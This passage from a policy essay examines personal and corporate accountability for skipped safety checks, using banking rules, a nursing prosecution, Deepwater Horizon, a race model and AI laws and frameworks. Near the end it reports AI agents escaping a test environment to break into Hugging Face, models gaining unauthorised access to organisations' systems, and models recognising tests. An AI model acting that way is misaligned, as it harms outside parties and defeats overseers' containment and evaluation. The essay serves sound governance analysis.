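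If the regime has changed behaviour, naming the managers responsible for each task may have done more than punishing them. The PRA attributes most of the success to managers seeing their responsibilities clearly. Its supervisors increasingly ask firms which senior manager will deal with a particular risk, and about 70% of supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. Someone whose name is beside a task cannot assume that a colleague is doing it. Naming could therefore help even if nobody is ever fined, although it would probably stop working if no consequence were possible.

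The UK government and regulators now want to halve the burden of the regime while keeping individual accountability. The government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), published in April, proposes to remove the annual certification of less senior staff from legislation and let regulators write a more flexible replacement. Firms could appoint some senior managers without prior approval, and regulators would decide when firms must report conduct breaches. These legal changes need an Act of Parliament, but most of the regulators' own smaller changes took effect on 24 April, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026).

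Several firms told the government that the annual certificate had become a formality. Large firms assess thousands of people each year, and many respondents saw no clear benefit. Firms have an interest in saying this, but a check that is easy to record and hard to inspect is also likely to become a formality. A minority of respondents feared that removing the certificate would weaken accountability below the top level.

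### A nurse in Nashville

In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, went to get a sedative for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient, before a scan. She typed the first two letters of its brand name, "VE", into an electronic medicine cabinet. When she couldn't find the sedative, she used an override, searched again, and took out vecuronium, a drug that paralyses the muscles. She did not notice the warning on the cap, or stop when she found that the drug was a powder, although the sedative is a liquid. Murphey stopped breathing, and she died the next day.

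Vaught admitted the mistake as soon as she learned of it. The hospital dismissed her, reached a confidential settlement with the family and did not report the error to regulators, though the law required it to. Federal inspectors found out from an anonymous tip the following autumn. Prosecutors charged Vaught in 2019, and at her trial in 2022 they used her own account of what she had done. The jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and neglect. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation. She had already lost her licence. Prosecutors did not charge the hospital or its managers.

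Vaught argued that overrides were routine. The hospital was having trouble with its computer systems, and staff had used at least 20 overrides for Murphey alone in three days, so the override is a poor reason to single Vaught out. But she also ignored several warnings before giving the drug, which is harder to excuse, and a colleague might well have stopped. Reasonable people applying just culture could put her in either of Marx's first two categories, and prosecutors argued for the third. The jury decided that she had not been reckless but still convicted her, so the criminal law punished conduct that just culture would normally protect.

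The prosecution also punished Vaught for the outcome of her mistakes. If Murphey had recovered, Vaught would almost certainly not have faced trial for the same mistakes. In the accountability experiments, people generally made better decisions when they had to answer for their process rather than the outcome.

Nurses' organisations warned that the case against Vaught would make other nurses hide their errors. That is plausible, since her openness helped convict her, but testing it would require error-reporting figures from before and after the verdict. The hospital's silence, which began more than a year before prosecutors charged anyone, is clearer evidence that institutions hide failures too.

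### Two men on a drilling rig

On 20 April 2010, gas from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 people. BP's two well-site leaders, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, had supervised a safety test that day. The crew lowered the pressure inside the well to see whether the cement at the bottom would keep oil and gas out. Pressure in the drill pipe should have stayed at zero, but it kept rising. They repeated the test through a different pipe, saw no flow, and accepted a mistaken explanation for the first reading.

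This was a failure of fidelity. The team did the check twice, but it did not catch the fault. The two men were on the rig, so their own lives also depended on getting it right. The presidential commission that investigated found that neither the regulator nor the industry had a standard procedure for running or interpreting the test. BP and the rig's owner had no procedure of their own either, and had not formally trained their staff to do the test. The commission blamed the disaster mainly on management failures.

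In 2012 prosecutors charged Kaluza and Vidrine with manslaughter over the 11 deaths. Courts threw out one set of manslaughter charges, and prosecutors dropped the other in 2015. Vidrine pleaded guilty to a minor pollution offence and received ten months' probation. A jury acquitted Kaluza of the same offence. BP pleaded guilty to 11 counts of manslaughter and agreed to pay $4 billion, but no senior executive faced charges for decisions that led to the explosion.

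One law that prosecutors used, the US statute on deaths aboard ships, helps explain who ended up in court. Under it, a crew member can be convicted for negligence, but an executive only for knowingly and wilfully allowing it. The person with less control over the operation therefore faces the stricter standard. The courts decided that well-site leaders were not the kind of crew the statute meant, so the charges against them under it failed.

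### Whom liability can influence

Prosecutors can most easily trace a death to the last person who touched the equipment, who can usually do the least to prevent another death. A nurse who fears punishment can reread the label, but cannot repair the hospital's computer system or hire another nurse. Threats do little to prevent slips, so punishment makes more sense for front-line staff who knowingly skip a check they have the time and tools to do.

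In the decision rule, liability for front-line staff changes only what each of them stands to lose. An executive who fears liability can change the conditions in which everyone else works, by reducing the time and trouble of the check, c, making skipped or hollow checks more likely to be caught, and paying for equipment that makes slips less likely. Random inspections in California reduced injuries by putting that kind of pressure on employers, but they acted on companies, so they do not show that personal liability would add much.

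The standard of proof affects whether an executive wants to know about problems:

| Standard | What makes an executive liable | Whether ignorance is a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine | Having the authority to prevent or correct a violation and not doing so | No, unless the executive was powerless |
| UK Senior Managers Regime | Not taking reasonable steps | Only if the executive took reasonable steps to find out |
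| US law on deaths aboard ships | Knowingly and wilfully allowing the neglect | Yes |

The UK standard seems the best compromise for complicated work. It penalises wilful ignorance but does not convict someone who ran good checks and still missed a fault. However, a manager can satisfy it with paperwork, as with any review of process, so regulators would need to test some of the checks themselves.

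Making executives liable creates a danger that they will suppress reports of failures, because they control what their staff write down and who gets promoted. Staley was fined for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that criticised a colleague he had brought to the bank. An executive who could go to prison would have even more reason to find out who was complaining. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want the person who objects to a decision to be protected like a Toyota assembly worker, who can pull a cord to stop the line without being punished. They also want the objector's pay and promotion not to depend on the decision going ahead. Staff need a way to report problems to someone their executives do not control, as American pilots can with NASA.

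## What people at AI developers stand to lose when a check is skipped

Some people who build advanced AI believe it could kill everyone, themselves included. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue their developers' intended goals, said in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10%. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for keeping AI to its intended goals once it far surpasses human abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. If he is right, the lives of staff at AI developers may depend on their own safety tests.

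That stake is weaker than a pilot's, because a pilot who checks the controls removes most of the danger the check addresses. An AI tester is exposed to every developer's models, and even a perfect test of one model doesn't reduce the danger from the others. In the decision rule c < pL + dS, p is the chance that skipping this check causes harm, which is far smaller than the chance that AI kills everyone. If that overall risk were 10% and spread evenly over 100 major releases by all developers, each release would add about one chance in a thousand, and a single test might remove only a fraction of that.

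The danger is also hard to see. The staff have survived every release so far, so their estimate of p could fall just as the hypothetical pilot's did.

Fear evidently doesn't stop people from building the technology. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic the day before Hubinger's post, wrote that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose sensible-sounding words for the press, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. A longer version of his posts, published in Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, compares his two employers. He thought many people at OpenAI had not really taken the risks to heart. He thought people at Anthropic understood the risks well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves. This is one man's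 impression of his former colleagues, though Hubinger's decision to stay is consistent with it.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed mathematically how teams could take large risks that they themselves would suffer from. Their model makes four assumptions:

1. Several teams, n of them, race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
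2. Each team picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins.
3. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
4. A team values its own safe success at 1 and any disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, it gets 1 − e, where e is the hostility between teams.

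A large μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, so the team that causes it loses as much as anyone.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Suppose every team has chosen the same s, and one of them lowers its level by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it on average and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se, and the cut brings an expected gain of εse/μ. The cut also has a cost. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, so the expected cost is ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

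s = μ / (en)

If μ is at least as large as en, they choose complete safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. With μ set to 1, the formula gives these results:

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

Hostility between teams makes winning more valuable, so they give up more safety to win. Adding teams also increases the danger. Each team is less likely to win, so its own recklessness is less likely to matter, but cutting safety improves its chances by as much as before.

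Knowing more makes the race more dangerous. If each team knows its own capability, the weak ones cut corners to compensate, and the chance of disaster for two fully hostile teams rises from 50% to 67%. Adding teams also raises the risk, with one exception. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, a larger field is more likely to have a very capable winner, who has little need to cut corners. With μ, the importance of capability, at 5 and hostility at 0.5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

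The model uses no data from real developers and assumes a single finish line. Its results also depend heavily on e. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster, and few people who fear for their lives would agree. If losing to a rival is only a hundredth as bad as a disaster, five teams choose complete safety as long as μ is at least 0.05. So the model doesn't show that people who are afraid of dying will race anyway.

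But the belief that Coxon describes could have the same effect as hostility. Suppose a team thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 60% chance. The team would rather win even if it bears the rival no ill will. It could also let its own AI's chance fall to 70% and still think that everyone is better off if it wins. If the rival thinks the same about itself, both will cut corners without feeling guilty.

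### A release decision in invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A chief executive can release a model now or spend another month on a safety test. Skipping the test adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that kills everyone. Releasing now makes his shares worth $5 million more than releasing after the delay. He values his own life at $10 million, as the pilot did in the earlier example.

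| Result of skipping the test (invented figures) | Amount |
|---|---|
| His gain from the early release | $5 million |
| Expected cost to him of his own death | $10,000 |
| Expected deaths among 8 billion people | 8 million |
| Expected cost to everyone, at $10 million a life | $80 trillion |

He gains 500 times what he personally risks. A very rich man might value his life at $1 billion, but he would still release the model because the risk would cost him only $1 million. He would wait only if he valued his life at more than $5 billion.

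Concern for other people changes the answer much more easily. If he would give up one dollar to save a stranger's life, he would value preventing the expected deaths at about $8 million, and he would run the test. Almost everyone cares about strangers more than that, so selfishness alone is a poor explanation for skipping such a test. More likely, he doesn't believe the risk is as high as one in a thousand, or he thinks a rival will soon release something equally dangerous, in which case his delay would save almost nobody.

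### Shares, deadlines and reputation

A more noticeable stake for people at AI developers is money. President Trump has argued that it is enough, telling reporters in September that AI executives won't let anything go wrong because "their companies are at stake", according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*.

Shares give their owner a reason to prevent an accident that could ruin the company, but also a reason to avoid delay. Suppose a safety test causes a month's delay that lowers the share price by 0.5%, while a serious accident would halve the price. An employee with $2 million in shares would lose $10,000 from the delay and $1 million from the accident, so the test benefits her financially only if it reduces the chance of an accident by more than one percentage point. An executive with $2 billion in shares would lose a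 thousand times as much in either case, so his threshold is the same. Owning more shares makes people care more about the company's value, but it doesn't make them favor safety over speed. It also gives them no financial reason to prevent harm to outsiders unless that harm would lower the share price.

The person who runs a test has to do the work of running it properly, and if the result is bad, she becomes the colleague who held up the launch. She seldom decides how much time she has. The executive who sets the release date does, and so determines much of c for everyone who tests the model. An early date makes a thorough test harder even if nobody orders a shortcut.

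Executives also make promises that are hard to keep if they delay a model's release. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years, while it prepared to sell shares to the public. A company has to pay for such commitments largely with revenue from models it has released or money from investors who expect more releases.

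Concern for their reputation could make people at AI developers more careful, but outsiders notice a late release much sooner than a rushed test. A tester who skips a check risks her standing among other researchers mainly if somebody can repeat her work and find what she missed. An executive is more likely to be known for the product than for the quality of the accompanying report.

Julie Guirado of the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, also blames the incentives. In Persuasion (2026), she writes that AI developers are acting rationally in a system that rewards progress now and leaves worrying until later. She wants companies to be legally responsible for foreseeable harm, and says carmakers fitted seat belts and airbags because they faced having to pay for injuries and were under pressure from insurers and legislators.

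### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Conscience can outweigh money for some people. Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he resigned after four months at Anthropic, two months before he would have owned any of his shares in the company. He told her that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still owns a stake in OpenAI.

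Jacob Coxon did not resign over a skipped check. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, and his job was to make models more capable, not to test them. He was worried about the future, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Anthropic says it is taking steps to put safety before speed when the two conflict, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

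His departure also runs against Taleb and Sandis's hope that exposure to risk gradually removes careless people. A resignation on grounds of conscience removes someone who was worried, and the company will probably replace him with someone less worried. It could still help if it makes other staff more willing to object, or makes customers and politicians ask harder questions. Coxon's post reached more than 115 million views within about a day. But we mostly hear about the people who resign, and a tester who stays and quietly insists on another week of work may do more for the quality of a check.

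### Which penalties reach a person

The threat of a personal penalty can change what someone does before they act. DeBardeleben (2026) points out in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that a company's liability affects the decision only indirectly, through whatever rules and controls the company adopts. He writes about AI agents, which have no career or professional standing to lose and cannot be deterred by prison. If a developer leaves a safety test to such an agent, the agent has nothing at stake, and any personal motive has to come from the people who set up the test and accept its results.

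The main laws on advanced AI penalize companies. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines a frontier developer as "a person" who trains a sufficiently large model, a term that in law generally includes companies. The penalties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), a developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, failing to report an incident or making a false statement about its safety work. A statement that was reasonable and made in good faith does not count as a violation.

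A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company the penalties cover. If the hypothetical chief executive owns 1% of his company, the fine costs him $10,000 even if the state is certain to impose it, far less than his $5 million gain. Lawmakers originally proposed a maximum of $10 million, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill.

For individual employees, SB 53 mainly offers protection when they report serious risks. Developers must also give employees who work on such risks a yearly reminder of their rights. But legislators dropped contractors from these protections, even though developers often use outside testers.

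New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows much the same pattern. An amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. "The entity" that fails to file a required disclosure faces a separate penalty of $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The European Union's AI Act has larger fines. It lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model, which in practice is also a company, up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

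Older laws still apply to individuals. For example, an executive who deceives investors about a model's safety could be charged with fraud. But none of the new penalties applies to an employee who skips a test or an executive who leaves no time for it.

### The sworn certificate in SB 1047

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, introduced by state senator Scott Wiener in 2024, came closer to holding a person responsible. Its early drafts required each developer of a very large model to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that it had complied with the bill's safety duties. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the certification. Perjury in California can carry up to four years in prison.

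Under SB 1047, an officer would have committed perjury only by knowingly making a false statement, not by honestly signing after a flawed test. Some opponents' claim that founders could go to prison for failing to foresee how others would misuse their models was therefore misleading. Wiener still replaced the criminal penalty with civil ones in August 2024. The final version kept an annual statement signed by a senior officer, but the governor vetoed the bill that September for other reasons. SB 53 does not require an officer to sign anything similar.

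The certificate would have given one named person a reason to ask how staff had done the tests. But the liability it created, like other liability that depends on knowledge, could also have discouraged that person from asking too closely.

### Bills that would punish individuals

In September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said that the creators of AI that does illegal things should "either face liability or criminal sanction" (Los Angeles Times, *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI*, 2026). Later that month he gave CNBC a summary of a planned bill, the Human Control Over AI Act (Stan, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, 2026). Under the bill, employees would face criminal penalties for disabling safeguards, shutdown switches, activity logs or containment systems, and for knowingly deploying a model without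 authorisation. The bill would also make deploying an AI model that destroys civilian populations a crime against humanity.

As of 18 November, Khanna was still only planning to introduce the bill, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a review by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, and the Senate and House versions went to committees. Individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the prison terms would apply to "certain company decisionmakers" as well as to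 people outside companies. The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act instead relies on fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports.

| Law or bill | Status in late 2026 | Main penalties fall on |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Large developers |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Large developers |
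| EU AI Act | In force | Model providers |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | Covered companies |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | In committee | Individuals and companies |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Planned | Includes individual employees |

Neither of the bills aimed at individuals would directly punish someone for doing a safety test badly. The crimes Khanna lists involve switching off a safeguard or deploying a model without permission. If a federal agency required certain tests before it gave permission, an executive who knowingly released a model without them could be guilty. But a tester who missed a dangerous ability because they gave the model too few attempts probably would not be.

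The threat of prison could outweigh the money in the hypothetical release decision. If the chief executive would pay $50 million to avoid prison, a one-in-ten chance of prison is as bad for him as losing $5 million. Added to the risk to his life, that is just enough to make him run the test. A one-in-a-hundred chance is not nearly enough. Prosecutions of American and British executives under comparable rules have been much rarer than one in ten, so the likelihood of prison may matter more than the length of the sentence.

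A law could also ease the race, because it would apply to every developer in the country. Executives who delay out of conscience lose ground to rivals, but a legal requirement to delay would bind their domestic rivals too. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, objected to rushing through any such rules because, he said, America would "lose the race to China". Domestic penalties would not stop foreign developers, but they could still make the race between American companies safer.

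### The case against personal liability

Prosecutors would have trouble showing what a competent AI developer should have done, because there is no settled test for whether an AI model is safe. In the Acme Markets case, by contrast, inspectors could find rodents in a warehouse, and everyone agreed that rodents should not be there. Coxon told Mills that models now recognise when someone is testing them, so a tester could follow the procedure perfectly and still get a misleading result. After a disaster, a jury might find it hard to tell that tester from a careless one.

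The threat of prison could also weaken the standards, because under SB 53 developers write their own frameworks. An executive who might go to prison for breaking a promise has a strong reason to promise less. The framework would then contain only tests the company was certain to finish on time.

Criminal penalties could also fall on the wrong people. The person who turns off an activity log is usually an engineer, tempted by a deadline that an executive set. Some safety tests also require staff to weaken safeguards to see what a model can do without them. OpenAI had made its models less likely to refuse hacking tasks in order to measure their abilities. In July 2026, an agent escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. DeBardeleben notes that no human directed each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the intrusion, but that people had chosen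 the task, reduced the refusals and relied on containment that failed. A different person may have made each of those choices, and each could reasonably have expected the others to do their part. Unless Khanna's bill exempts authorised tests, it could make some of the most useful ones illegal.

Fear of prosecution might also stop people from looking for problems. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic in May but did not understand its importance until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained access to real organisations' systems without permission. Staff who risked prison over how they had set up those tests would have had good reason to search less thoroughly, or to take legal advice before writing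 anything down.

These objections apply more strongly to penalties for mistakes and bad outcomes than to a narrow offence of lying to a regulator about which tests staff ran. Someone signing a certificate about those tests does not have to guess what a court will later consider safe. Executives could still protect themselves by staying ignorant, but a more detailed certificate would make that harder. It could require the signer to name the people who ran each test, state how long they had, and attach any written objections, so an executive who had never asked about the tests would be unable to complete it.

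## Who can require an AI developer to run its checks

A signed certificate about a model's safety tests helps only if someone can hold the model back when the certificate is missing or its answers are unsatisfactory. In the United States, someone with the power to do that currently nearly always works for the developer.

### Who can stop a release inside the company

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the decision in steps. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and some systems that only its staff will use.

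1. Staff run automated tests for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, in hacking, and in speeding up AI research. They put the results in a capabilities report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. It can ask for deeper tests, including tests by outsiders.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the group judges whether they reduce the risk enough.
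4. The group sends a recommendation to the chief executive, or to someone the chief executive has picked, who decides whether to release the model.
5. The board can reverse that decision.

The advisory group cannot block OpenAI's leaders, who may decide without it. The framework states that the group has no power to "filibuster". The leaders also appoint its members to one-year terms and choose whether to reappoint them. This may make members less willing to challenge them, just as a first officer would probably challenge the captain less if the captain decided each year whether to keep him on.

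Only the board can overrule the chief executive. Its safety committee can review decisions and demand reports, but the framework does not require the board or the committee to approve a release beforehand, so the board may have to act afterwards. Any employee can also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material, which would make it hard for a chief executive to hide that they had ignored a warning.

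In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes controls at three stages: sealed-off computer environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release.

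The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads Anthropic's current policy as letting a senior officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust each veto big advances in capability. The Trust is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who can choose most of its board. The blogger also thinks the policy is a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

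*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes one case in which the Trust's approval is compulsory. Anthropic may argue that a model is dangerous but adds little to the danger from models that rivals have already released. If its risk report relies partly on that argument, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic can still go ahead even if the report states that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high.

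In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of these reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. This addresses part of a problem seen in Gujarat, where plants picked their own pollution auditors. The Trust still gets most of its information from briefings by Anthropic, the company it is supposed to restrain.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework requires staff to write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, when a model reaches a danger threshold. A corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release, but the framework does not name an executive who is accountable for the decision.

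Under OpenAI's framework, if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it announces the change publicly, judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the other developer. The last condition should prevent a race to the bottom, but it depends on each company judging its rival's safeguards fairly. Two companies that each think they are the more careful one could both relax their safeguards.

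### How the frameworks score

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, compared these documents with practice in aviation, nuclear power and finance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria and includes a supporting quotation and the reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check them.

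Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The researchers also worked out what an imaginary company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median company | Imaginary company with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and judging risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
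| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest for governance, which also needs the least new science. For example, a company can appoint a risk officer even if it doesn't know how to measure a model's ability to deceive its testers.

Anthropic scored 75% for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk. Microsoft, G42 and Cohere each scored 25%, and the rest of the 12 companies scored zero. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, meaning a team that checks whether colleagues follow the company's own rules.

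The rules on when to stop were also loose. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate", and Stelling and colleagues often could not tell who had the final decision or a veto. OpenAI's framework is clearer, since it gives the decision to the chief executive. But every company scored below 25% for saying how much risk it would accept. If a company's limit is an "acceptable" level of risk, nobody outside the company can tell whether it has exceeded that limit. An airline can tell from recorder data that a crew should have abandoned a landing, because the limits are in feet and knots.

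These scores measure only written commitments. A company could write an excellent framework and ignore it, or run careful checks that it never wrote down. The researchers chose the criteria and had to use judgement in applying them. A field a few years old would also be expected to fall short of industries that have had decades to learn from accidents, and several companies have since revised their frameworks. Still, it is hard to hold a company to a rule it never wrote, so gaps in a framework matter even where the company's practice is better.

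### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

1. **Controls.** Staff monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and after release, and make sure that it does not break into other systems.
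2. **An internal team.** Its members check that those controls work and that colleagues fix any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This person or firm judges independently whether the controls work.
4. **A committee of independent board members.** It hears from all of the above and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

A large bank has much the same arrangement. The second layer would fill the gap at seven of the 12 companies in the SaferAI study. The fourth layer lets the auditor report to someone other than the executives who want to launch.

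However, Mascellino doesn't mention a common auditor, an agreed method or a penalty. Each company can apparently find its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did. Two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about similar models because one gave the model better tools or more attempts, and nobody would know which to believe. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards, so a common method could follow.

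The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The only sanction left, S in the decision rule, is embarrassment. Embarrassment can work very well, as it does between two pilots or among the heads of nuclear companies, but only if somebody sees the failure and tells people whose opinion matters.

### Evaluators inside the building

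Someone who works beside the testers could see such a failure. In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that he wants them to verify that companies follow their own safety practices and commitments. *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk backed the essay.

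Letting an evaluator sit in on the testers' meetings would address the weakness seen in Ontario's hospitals, where the ministry saw only percentages. The evaluator could learn things the testers might leave out of their final report, such as that they had three days instead of ten, or that they stopped trying after the first prompt failed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at power plants for similar reasons.

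But those inspectors work for a regulator that can shut the plant. Employee-level access lets an evaluator see that a test is rushed but doesn't give them the power to extend it. Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change what companies do without other tools. She wants standards for measurement, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix what evaluators find, and a clear statement of who is responsible for what. Without these, she warns, evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise".

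In September, Musk suggested instead that rival developers, including three or four in China, test one another's models before release. Peer inspection seems to work for nuclear operators, but they share the cost of a serious accident, and US power companies mostly serve separate regions. AI developers compete for the same customers and have no similar scheme for sharing the cost of accidents, so a tester might be tempted to fail a rival's good model or copy it.

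### A standards body for the industry

In July 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

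FINRA is a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. It has power because the law requires nearly every firm that trades for the public to join. FINRA can inspect, fine and expel its members, and an expelled firm can no longer trade for the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA.

The body the companies are planning would lack most of this. They want to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out what each company's voluntary promises require, and accredit auditors. Its planners have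 not settled whether it should test models itself.

Accrediting auditors and defining what a promise means would fill two of the gaps in the White House Accord, but a developer that disliked the result could apparently stay out. The planners do not expect Meta, or many developers of models that anyone can download, to join the first round. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products.

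李 reports that the three companies sought a joint framework with the government before turning to self-regulation, and that the White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator. The order stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed the idea, and officials told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The federal government has a testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but people in the industry told reporters that it lacks the expertise and money to examine the most complex models. They have an interest in saying so while they plan their own body, but the claim is plausible because inspectors are often underfunded.

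### What the law requires before a release

California, New York and the European Union have put legal force behind some of these checks.

| Law | Before release | Who can look | Largest penalty on the company | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model | No routine inspector; the state receives incident reports, and the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
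| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | A new office in the state's financial regulator; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks | The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and test the model itself | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

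Illinois has also followed California, with SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach behind California's SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but makes them disclose the evidence so that officials can verify it. Legislators hope to learn from that evidence what stricter rules should require.

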